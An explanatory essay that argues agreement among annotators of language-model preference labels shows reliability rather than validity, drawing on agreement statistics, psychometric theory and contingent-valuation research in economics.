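# Why agreement between annotators does not show that preference labels are valid

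## Preference labels and how agreement on them is measured

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person chose or scored higher. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called annotators or raters to produce thousands of these labels. The developers train models to give answers like the ones annotators chose, and use further labels to judge whether a new model answers better than an old one.

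Most of the prompts have no answer key, so nobody can check each label against a correct answer. Developers tend instead to report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators gave the same item the same label. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is the degree to which a measurement repeats when the rater changes. Labels are valid if evidence supports interpreting them as measures of a stated target, such as helpfulness, and agreement alone does not show this.

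### What an annotator sees and records

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's remembered tastes, includes a coffee drinker who accepts only hand-poured, single-origin cups. At a market-hall counter, with enough wristband credit for anything on offer, this person asks what to order. One candidate reply recommends an Ethiopian pour-over, taken black, and another recommends the house drip coffee. An annotator would read the request and both replies, then click on the better one, probably the pour-over. In a second version, the wristband covers only the self-serve urn, so the drip coffee becomes the sensible order. An annotator whose screen left out the wristband could not tell the two cases apart, but their click would look the same in the data as one from an annotator who had seen that information.

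Real annotation pages follow this pattern with longer texts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts compared research reports written by AI systems. The page showed two reports side by side as "Report 1" and "Report 2", in random order and without model names. The expert had to choose the one they preferred, with no option for a tie, and then write one to three sentences on the main reason. A confidence rating was optional. The choice went into the dataset, and the reasons were used only for auditing.

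Some projects record how strongly annotators prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid. Three to five annotators judged each pair.

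### From labels to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual route in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model is a second neural network. It takes a prompt and a response as input and gives a single number, r, as output. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links those numbers to choices:

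P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* that adding a constant to every score in a set of comparisons changes no probability, so scores from separate sets do not share a scale.

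To train the reward model on the recorded choices, the developer computes the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice in each labelled pair, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The developer then adjusts the model repeatedly, in small steps, to reduce the total loss across the dataset. Any feature of the text that helps predict the choices, such as accuracy, tone or length, can come to raise the score.

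The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard form of this last step, which includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. It also describes direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Modern training also includes other stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In Lambert's account, preference training mainly handles style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, for which an answer key is least likely to exist.

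Several annotators usually judge each pair, and many projects keep only the majority choice. Suppose two of three annotators prefer the pour-over. If the developer trains on all three votes, the best-fitting probability for that pair alone is two thirds, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the pair is recorded as a win for the pour-over, just as it would be after a unanimous vote, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

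### Counting agreement

Raw agreement between two raters is the share of items to which they gave the same label. With three raters, two common measures are the share of items on which all three agree and the share of rater pairings that agree. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), three people judged each of 150 pairs of conversations with customer-service agents. All three agreed on 77 conversation pairs, or 51%. Agreement in the same data is 67.6% when counted by rater pairings, because one of the three pairings still agrees when the raters split two to one.

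Either figure includes agreement that would arise by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will match half the time, and for this reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls raw agreement an inadequate measure. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall habits but labelled independently of the other. Take two raters and 100 pairs of answers:

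| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater 1 picks A half the time and rater 2 picks it 60% of the time, so by chance both would pick A on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50. Kappa is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could take: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On graded scales such as NVIDIA's, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones.

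Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters on each item and estimates chance agreement from how often the group as a whole used each label. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed among the items at random. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels and graded scales. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, its estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of one label. This estimate is highest, at one half, when the labels are equally common, and falls towards 0 as one label's share approaches 1, while kappa's estimate rises towards 1.

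### When one label dominates

That difference hardly matters until the labels become lopsided. Lu and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of 200 test items, and one question was whether each item made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement is 99.5%. Someone who accepts everything will match someone who accepts 99.5% of items exactly 99.5% of the time by chance, so the excess over chance is nil and Cohen's kappa is 0. These were checks on test items rather than preference labels, but the arithmetic holds for any two-way judgment. Here are all five measures for the worked example above and for the PairPref check:

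| Measure | Worked example, 100 pairs | PairPref check, 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 99.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.39 | −0.003 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.995 |

Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that, with two raters and two outcomes, the problem tends to start once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, and it recommends using AC1 instead. Yet a low kappa can still be informative. On another PairPref question, whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one annotator rejected three of 400 cases and the other rejected six, but they never rejected the same case. Agreement was 97.75% and kappa was −0.010. Kappa is the more useful figure for judging whether those annotators could be relied on to catch faulty items. On a third question,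 both annotators accepted all 400 cases, which left kappa undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Schmidt and colleagues found a milder case when they had people grade search results. Annotators said that a document fully answered the query only 11.8% of the time, and on that question kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Labels in safety evaluations are also often nearly all "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa. The verbal grades used for one coefficient also don't apply to another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 with the grades used for kappa, but *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* applies a single cut-off of 0.80 to both.

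Ordinary A-or-B comparisons mostly avoid the problem, because developers shuffle which response appears on which side. Chance agreement is then near one half, and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives the same information on a different scale. However, the labels can still be unbalanced. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the labels in MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, favoured response B by 1.78 to 1.

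### Recent figures

Lv and colleagues give one of the more detailed recent accounts of agreement. Their dataset holds 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Raw pairwise agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, the value the shortcut for shuffled pairs gives. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

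Other 2026 figures are both lower and higher than this one. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, three annotators barely agreed on which response was better. Agreement was much higher in *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges on very long videos and uses pairs in which one answer was designed to be better. All three annotators agreed on 126 of its 152 pairs, which gives an average agreement of about 89% between any two of them.

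| Study | Raw agreement between two raters | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | Cohen's kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| Chang and colleagues | 67.6% | Krippendorff's alpha 0.35 |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 72.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| *PlaylistEval* | about 89% | not given |

Part of this spread comes from the choice of pairs. Lv and colleagues kept the two strongest reports for each query because a model would learn little from a pair with an obvious winner. The same 16 experts would surely have agreed more often on easier pairs.

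Weighted agreement figures for graded scales need to be interpreted separately from unweighted ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, but they computed it after removing outlying annotations and the most disputed samples. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for the individual annotations in MultiPref.

There is no settled standard for how much agreement is enough. Lv and colleagues call their 0.428 "moderate", following a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong, so 0.428 would fall below its acceptable range.

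### "Annotators agree, so the labels are good"

Papers usually move from an agreement coefficient to a judgment about the labels with little argument. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) states in one sentence that agreement between annotators averaged 0.681 on a weighted kappa and that this supports using the majority preference as the human reference. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) cites 97.23% agreement among annotators as validation that its dataset was constructed reliably. Lv and colleagues likewise present their agreement figures as validating the reliability of their data.

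These authors can fairly call what they measured "reliability", but they make a stronger claim when they treat the majority label as the correct answer and score models against it. All five measures are calculated from the labels alone, without any outside measure of which response was better.

Much routine quality control relies on the same inference. Lv and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched at least 80% of the "gold" labels on 20 practice pairs, and they had chosen those labels by agreeing among themselves. During production, they flagged any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.4 for review. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a predecessor of NVIDIA's later dataset, describes removing the work of annotators who consistently had low agreement with others.

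Developers also drop items on which people differ. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition in emotion recognition, collected 1,000 comparisons for its test set and kept the 380 with consensus. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only cases on which three annotators were unanimous. It left out, for example, distinctive formatting styles that some annotators might find readable and others might find out of place in formal writing. Wang and colleagues excluded a sample if its three closest annotations lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. These are different problems, but the rule removes the sample without establishing which one occurred.

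## Reliability, validity and the inequality that links them

Psychologists have faced the same problem since at least the 1920s, because they can't look up a person's intelligence or extraversion to check a test score. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, offers a theory of reliability, meaning how repeatable scores are, along with rival accounts of what makes a measurement valid and an inequality that links reliability to validity.

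### The true score is whatever repeats

Classical test theory splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

A person's "true score" is the average result of repeated measurements, which may differ from the correct value. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2017), a doctoral thesis from 2003, explains this with an old thought experiment. A researcher asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, wipes his memory and asks again, many times. Mr Brown is unsure, so his answers vary. His true score is the average of all those answers, and the error in any one answer is its difference from that average.

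In classical test theory, errors therefore average zero by definition, because anything that does not cancel out counts as part of the true score. Astronomers who averaged repeated sightings of a planet, by contrast, had to assume that their errors cancelled out, and could be wrong. If Mr Brown says yes every time to please the researcher, the effect of his wish to please is part of his true score.

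Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

This ratio equals the squared correlation between T and X. Researchers can't erase people's memories between measurements, so they estimate the ratio from repetitions they can arrange, such as testing people twice or having several raters judge the same items. If two repetitions have the same true scores and are equally noisy, the correlation between them equals the reliability.

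Which differences count as error depends on how the labeling is repeated. When different annotators label the same pair of responses, the pair's true score is the share of all potential annotators who would choose response A. Anything that makes annotators choose differently is error, whether it is a slip or a lasting preference. If the annotators are interchangeable, Fleiss' kappa estimates the reliability of a single label. Lv and colleagues found a kappa of 0.428 for research reports, which means that stable differences between pairs account for about 43% of the variance in single labels. The other 57% comes from which annotator judged the pair and from momentary variation in that annotator's judgment.

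Reliability also depends on the items. Lv and colleagues chose closely matched reports, which probably lowered their kappa, because the true scores of such pairs vary little.

A test that measures nothing of interest can easily be highly reliable. Borsboom imagines a test that asks whether a person would like to be a military leader, sets an arithmetic problem, and records whether the person is over six feet tall. The tester adds up the item scores and multiplies the sum by the number of letters in the person's name. The result would hardly change from one sitting to the next, so the test would probably be highly reliable. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) argue in *Validity and Truth* that every test measures its own true score perfectly, so the true score cannot stand in for what a researcher wants to measure.

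A true score can differ from the actual value of what is being measured even without bias. In another of Borsboom's examples, a diagnostic test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the people who have it, and its mistakes are purely random. If 1 stands for having the disease, a patient who has it has a true score of 0.80 rather than 1. Similarly, if 1 stands for the more accurate of two responses and 80% of annotators would pick it, the pair's true score is 0.80, even though the correct label is 1.

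Researchers still often defend a test by citing its reliability. Borsboom repeats a description of reliability as "the poor man's validity coefficient", and papers that offer a kappa as validation of their preference labels use it as a substitute for evidence of validity.

### Validity for a stated use

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, give the most widely accepted definition of validity. As Petersen (2024) reports in *Validity*, the 2014 edition defines it as how strongly theory and evidence back a particular interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. The same scores can therefore be more valid for one purpose than for another. *Reliability and Validity* (2018) gives the example of an extroversion test with items such as "People say I talk too loudly". The test might measure loudness of voice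 as its designer intended, but an employer using it to choose telemarketers would need further evidence.

This definition owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. He used "score" broadly enough to include ratings and measures of the quality of artistic products, so the term also covers preference labels.

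Messick identified two main ways a measurement can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the target, as when annotators judge a medical answer on clarity and never check the dosage. It can also pick up something extra, which he called construct-irrelevant variance and described as "excess reliable variance" because the extra influence is stable and so counts towards reliability. Whether something is extra depends on the target. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader ability that includes communication. Likewise, an attractive layout may be part of what makes a response pleasant to read, but it is a distraction if the label is meant to show which response is correct.

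Messick distinguished six aspects of validity: the content of the assessment, the mental processes behind people's responses, the structure of the scoring, how far results generalize, their relations to other measures, and their consequences. Agreement between raters is a small part of this scheme. It bears on how far results generalize, as does consistency across tasks and occasions.

An instruction to click on "the better response" leaves the target open. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with a statistics problem. Response A is a complete, handsomely formatted solution with a mistake in the last step. Response B is a plain and correct explanation of the method that leaves the final calculation to the student. There are at least four things that an annotator's choice between them might measure:

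| Possible target | What the label would have to follow | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | Which response appeals on a quick read | A |
| Considered preference | Which response the annotator would choose after checking both and thinking it over | Depends on the annotator |
| Correctness | Which response has fewer errors | B |
| Benefit to the user | Which response leaves the student better off | Probably B, though only the student's later work could show it |

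A label favoring A would be good evidence about first impressions but wrong about correctness. The annotator is also rarely the student who asked, so a label that accurately records the annotator's preference may still be a poor guide to what would help the student.

### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom disagrees with Messick and the *Standards*. In his view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends the same account. On this account, validity is a yes-or-no property of the test itself, separate from how precisely the test measures the attribute.

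Much of Borsboom's argument is against treating validity as a correlation. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are closely correlated, because both depend on the distance and strength of the discharge, but a device that records thunder does not measure lightning. Similarly, height and weight have a correlation of about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. A valid instrument can also show no correlation with what it measures. If every rod in a batch has the same length, a perfect metre stick gives correct readings that do not correlate with length, because the length does not vary.

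Borsboom also objects to making validity a property of interpretations. He describes a "number test" that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation that these numbers measure no psychological attribute is very well supported, so on this view it is valid, even though the test is worthless. A defender of Messick could answer that the only relevant interpretations are those that say "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom replies that calling such an interpretation valid then just means that it is true.

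For preference labels, the causal account suggests asking whether annotators would have chosen differently if a response had been less accurate but had looked the same. A yes-or-no answer is not enough for a developer, because a panel whose choices depend only slightly on accuracy would pass this test. The developer also needs to know how much of the labels reflects accuracy and how much reflects other things.

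The account also requires the attribute to exist independently of the measurement, which is doubtful for some targets. Borsboom regards socioeconomic status as an index that researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood, so he thinks the question of validity applies only to those components. "Overall helpfulness" may be similar. If a developer defines it as a weighted mix of accuracy, clarity and tone, there is no separate helpfulness for the labels to measure, but we can still ask whether they measure accuracy.

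### Why reliability limits validity

The inequality concerns the validity coefficient, which is psychometricians' term for the correlation between the observed scores and the target. Under the *Standards*' definition, this coefficient is one piece of evidence about validity, and Borsboom denies that it is validity. But it is a convenient measure of how closely labels follow a target.

Write Q for the target, and suppose that the error E is unrelated to it. The covariance between scores and target then comes entirely from the true score:

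cov(X, Q) = cov(T, Q) + cov(E, Q) = cov(T, Q)

Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Q turns the left side into a correlation. The standard deviation of T divided by that of X is the square root of the reliability, so the right side splits into two factors:

corr(X, Q) = corr(T, Q) × √reliability

No correlation can be greater than 1, and therefore:

validity coefficient ≤ √reliability

With a reliability of 0.81, the validity coefficient can be at most 0.90, and with a reliability of 0.36, at most 0.60. Lv and colleagues' kappa of 0.428 limits the validity coefficient of a single expert's label to 0.65, provided that what the label is meant to measure is a fact about the two reports that doesn't depend on who judges them.

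The inequality sets no minimum for validity. The factor corr(T, Q) describes how well the stable part of the labels follows the target, and it can be zero or negative at any level of reliability. A study of agreement estimates only the other factor. Borsboom's three-item test could have a reliability of 0.95, and so a maximum validity of 0.97, and still have zero correlation with any trait that interests psychologists.

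Noise in the criterion lowers the observed correlation between the criterion and the labels. If the criterion is an independent measure whose errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the maximum expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.428 for the labels and 0.64 for the criterion, the correlation would be only 0.52 even if the labels followed the target as closely as their noise allowed. A low correlation may therefore be partly due to noise in the criterion.

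### Two panels of raters

A small model shows how reliability and validity can point in opposite directions. Each rater scores a response as follows:

score = a × quality + b × polish + noise

Quality is the target, and polish stands for surface appeal, such as neat formatting or a confident tone. The two are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the noise is independent across raters. Raters on the same panel share the weights a on quality and b on polish, so the quality and polish terms are the same for each of them. Reliability is (a² + b²) divided by the total variance, and the validity coefficient is a divided by the square root of the total variance.

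Raters on panel 1 mostly reward polish and have little noise. Raters on panel 2 ignore polish but are erratic.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality (a) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight on polish (b) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Noise variance | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Total variance | 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.20 = 1 | 0.36 + 0 + 0.64 = 1 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Ceiling on validity | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Validity coefficient | 0.40 | 0.60 |
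| Two raters choose the same response | 80% of pairs | 62% of pairs |
| One rater chooses the higher-quality response | 63% of pairs | 70% of pairs |

The last two rows convert the correlations into A-or-B choices, assuming that quality, polish and noise all follow bell curves. Two sets of scores with correlation r rank a pair of responses the same way in a fraction 1 − arccos(r)/π of pairs. Panel 1's 80% agreement would be higher than every recent figure listed earlier except PlaylistEval's, and panel 2's 62% would be lower than all but AttuneBench's. A developer who chose the panel with higher agreement would get the one that is worse at recognising quality.

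More labels of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because any weights for which a² + b² = 0.80 give panel 1 the same reliability and agreement rate. The validity coefficient is 0 if the raters respond only to polish (a = 0) and 0.89 if they respond only to quality (b = 0). The developer cannot distinguish these cases using the labels alone and needs separate information about quality.

Averaging over several raters divides the noise variance by the number of raters and leaves the shared part unchanged. The results for the two panels are very different:

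| Raters averaged | Panel 1 reliability | Panel 1 validity | Panel 2 reliability | Panel 2 validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

As raters are added, panel 2 approaches 1, but panel 1 cannot exceed 0.4/√0.8, or about 0.45, because all its raters make the same mistake. With enough raters, a majority vote in panel 2 would almost always choose the higher-quality response, compared with only about 65% of the time in panel 1. Three annotators per pair is a common arrangement, and averaging their scores would raise panel 2 from 0.60 to 0.79.

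The comparison depends on quality and polish being uncorrelated. If careful writers tend to produce both, with a correlation of 0.5, panel 1's validity coefficient rises to 0.70. This is higher than the coefficient for a single rater from panel 2, though averaging still cannot raise panel 1's above 0.76. Judging by polish therefore works reasonably well when polished responses also tend to be good.

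Borsboom's account helps explain why that success is fragile. In this second case, raters who responded only to polish would have a positive validity coefficient, like the device that records thunder and seems to track lightning. But quality would not affect their choices, so the correlation would disappear among responses where polish and quality were uncorrelated.

### Moss's question

According to a common maxim, reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. In a 1994 article, the educational measurement theorist Pamela Moss challenged the claim that it is necessary. As *when assessment fails* reports, she argued that an assessment can be valid without being reliable if "reliable" means that independent measures give consistent results.

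Moss was concerned with assessments such as portfolios, in which students submit collections of their own work. *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2024) sets out Moss's argument. The tasks may differ from one student's portfolio to the next, and a reader has to judge several tasks together, so readers can agree too little for schools to accept their judgments for important decisions. Schools could raise agreement by giving everyone the same tasks and training readers to apply the same rules. In Moss's view, that would exclude some of the intellectual work that portfolios are good at showing, along with what readers know about the student's circumstances.

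Moss took her alternative from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. The readers who know the context best would each interpret the whole portfolio and defend their interpretation with evidence from it. They could change their minds as they argued, and would decide by consensus or compromise. They would examine their disagreements, which ordinary scoring procedures treat as error. Moss wanted alternatives for the cases where reliability worked poorly, but did not propose abandoning it.

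Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that validity is possible without reliability if the word means a particular coefficient, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion. In 2004 he added, as O'Neill reports, that a measure consisting only of error could not support any valid conclusion. This seems right, and it is consistent with Moss's point, because a low correlation between raters does not show that a measure consists only of error.

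Readers can also use expert judgment and still agree. O'Neill describes a system for placing students in college writing courses in which each reader judged students against the course that reader had most recently taught. Their placement decisions were more reliable than those from conventional standardized scoring.

Moss's condition corresponds to the assumption, used to derive the inequality, that error is unrelated to the target. This assumption is reasonable if the target is a fact about two responses, such as which has fewer mistakes, because that fact is the same whoever judges them. It fails if the target is each annotator's own considered preference, because personal taste is then part of the target, but a coefficient based on agreement between annotators counts it as error.

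Suppose that 20% of the variance in people's scores comes from preferences they all share, 70% from stable personal taste and 10% from momentary noise. Reliability between people is then 0.20, which suggests that validity can be at most √0.20, or 0.45. Yet each person's scores correlate at √0.90, or 0.95, with that person's own preferences. The inequality still holds if it uses test-retest reliability, the degree to which the same person gives the same answers again, because that is 0.90 and its square root is 0.95.

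Averaging also has the opposite effect from the one it had on panel 2. An average over many people removes personal taste along with the noise and leaves only the shared 20%, so it correlates at only about 0.47 with any one person's preferences. A developer who wants to know what people in general like may accept that loss, but one who wants to tailor responses to individual users is better off with the single person's labels.

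Test-retest reliability is hard to estimate. Borsboom points out that people remember their earlier answers and change between sittings, and that classical test theory does not say how long to wait before retesting. Annotators who remember what they clicked will look more consistent than they are, while those whose tastes have changed will look careless. Retest reliability also sets only an upper limit on validity. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either will give the same answers every time, whatever they would prefer on reflection.

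The ceiling of 0.65 therefore applies to Lv and colleagues' labels only if they are meant to show a fact about the reports, such as which one is more accurate. If they are meant to record each expert's own preference, the ceiling would depend on how consistently the same experts chose when shown the same reports again.

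## Contingent valuation: repeatable answers whose accuracy is disputed

Economists who put money values on the environment have often asked the same question again months or years later, a check that annotation projects seldom report. The answers have mostly been stable, but economists still disagree about whether those answers are accurate.

### Asking people for a price

Nobody sells a cleaner river, so no market price shows what one is worth to the people who live near it. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a programme that would clean up the river and ask people what they would pay for it. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, describe the usual order of such a survey. Researchers introduce the sponsor and the topic, ask what respondents already know, and explain what the programme would do, how people would pay for it and what would happen without it. They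 then ask the question about money, check whether respondents understood, and ask about their circumstances. The money question is often a vote, such as whether the respondent would support the programme if it added $40 to their taxes. Researchers ask different people about different sums and estimate the spread of values from the share who say yes to each.

Surveys can also cover what Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls passive use value. People may be willing to give something up to protect a wilderness that they will never visit, and that perhaps no one will, and their purchases do not generally reveal this. Large sums can depend on such values. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the federal government and the state commissioned contingent valuation surveys to estimate the damage to the public, and Exxon's experts published critiques of the method.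 Researchers on both sides had an interest in the dispute. Carson and Hanemann worked on Alaska's study, and Jerry Hausman, a prominent critic of the method, edited a volume of critiques from Exxon's side.

### Spread and bias

The target is the largest sum a person could pay for the improvement and still be exactly as well off as without it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the sum that makes the two sides of this equation equal:

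v(Q₁, y − WTP) = v(Q₀, y)

Here v is the person's well-being, y is their income, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the quality of the environment before and after the programme. Nobody can observe this sum directly, so economists treat a survey's estimate as the true average value plus an error. Reliability concerns how much that error varies from one application of the method to the next, while validity concerns its average, the bias.

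The economists' "true value" therefore differs from the true score of classical test theory, which is the average of repeated answers. Suppose that households would really pay an average of $20 for the cleaner river, but a survey of 400 of them gives an average of $27, with a standard deviation of $40. The standard error is $40/√400, or $2. Surveying 1,600 households would cut it to $1, and a repeat survey would probably give an average near $27 again. The researchers would be more confident in their estimate, but the bias would still be $7.

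Without access to the true value, economists look for indirect evidence of three kinds:

| Kind of validity | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether each step of the study suits the target | The survey describes the programme clearly and names a believable way of paying for it |
| Construct | Whether the estimates relate to other things as theory predicts | Fewer people say yes as the price rises |
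| Criterion | Whether the estimates match a measure that economists trust more | Survey votes match the result of a real referendum |

Researchers often check construct validity by testing for convergence, which means that two methods give similar values for the same thing. For example, they might compare a survey's estimate of a lake's value with an estimate from the travel-cost method, which infers the value from what visitors spend to get there. Similar results are encouraging, but both methods could be biased in the same direction. If the results differ, either or both methods could be wrong.

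Agreement between two annotators is open to the same doubt and is probably weaker evidence of validity. A survey and a record of car journeys have different sources of error. Two annotators follow the same instructions and read the same pair of responses, so they have more opportunities to make the same mistake.

### The answers are stable

About ten studies published between 1982 and 2005 tested whether contingent valuation gives similar results when repeated, and found evidence that it does. One worry was that people were repeating answers they remembered. In 1995, Teisl and colleagues added an independent control group and still found similar answers. In 1998, McConnell and colleagues concluded that people's earlier and later answers were correlated in their data because of lasting differences between people's preferences, not because of memory.

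Values can also change for good reasons. Loureiro and Loomis found that people in Spain put a lower value on the effects of an oil spill in 2009 than in 2006. They attributed the fall to the recession between the two surveys, so even a perfectly accurate survey might have given different results when repeated.

A noisy survey can pass a retest too easily, because researchers usually count a retest as a success if they cannot detect a difference between the two averages. If each average has a standard error of $10, the two would have to differ by about $28 for a conventional test to detect a difference. Even a precise retest shows only how much the estimates vary, so it cannot reveal a bias that was present both times.

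### Stated and actual payments

Researchers look for such a bias by offering some people a good for real money, asking others what they would pay, and comparing the results. Sometimes the same people do both. The amount by which stated values exceed actual ones is called hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies, keeping only those that had elicited both values in the same way. Stated values averaged 2.60 times actual ones, but a few extreme results pulled up that average, and the median ratio was 1.35. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08.

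The median better describes a typical experiment, but because of the long tail, a single survey could be far from it. The ratio also tended to rise with the stated value. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicted a ratio of 1.84 for a stated value of $7.18 and 2.59 for $26.55. Elsewhere in the paper they say the ratio is essentially 1 for a stated value of $10, so it is unclear how much bias remains when the values are small. They also warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of model. A later and larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two.

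The direction of the bias depends on what contingent valuation is compared with. Carson and three co-authors reported in 1996 that it gave values averaging 0.89 times those inferred from behaviour such as travel and house purchases. Economists regard that comparison as a test of convergence, meaning whether the two methods agree, because the behavioural estimates also rest on many assumptions. Cash experiments are a stronger test, but Murphy and colleagues still had to assume that actual payments are an unbiased measure of what people would truly pay.

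Defenders of the method reply that many of these experiments did not test contingent valuation as economists practise it. Experimenters often stressed that the exercise was hypothetical and nobody would have to pay, so participants had little reason to answer carefully. In a good policy survey, researchers tell respondents that officials will consider the results, and they describe a payment that everyone would have to make if the programme went ahead. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and Contingent Values*, describe this attention to consequences as a new paradigm for thinking about hypothetical bias. Some experiments support the reply, since they found no bias when people believed their answers could affect the outcome. Surveys also performed well in five studies that compared them with real referendums.

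If the defenders are right, a survey's accuracy depends partly on whether respondents think their answers matter. A retest would not detect the inaccuracy, because people who think nothing is at stake can give equally inflated answers both times. Annotators seem closer to the participants in the purely hypothetical experiments. An annotator who picks the pour-over for the coffee drinker at the market hall neither drinks it nor spends any credit on it.

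### Do people pay more for more?

Economists also argue about how answers should change when the good changes. In a scope test, researchers ask one group to value a small improvement and another group to value a larger one that includes it. If people want the extra improvement, the second group should give a higher value, or at least not a lower one.

In the best-known failure, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were roughly the same. A retest could have reproduced each average without revealing the problem, which appears only when the three are compared.

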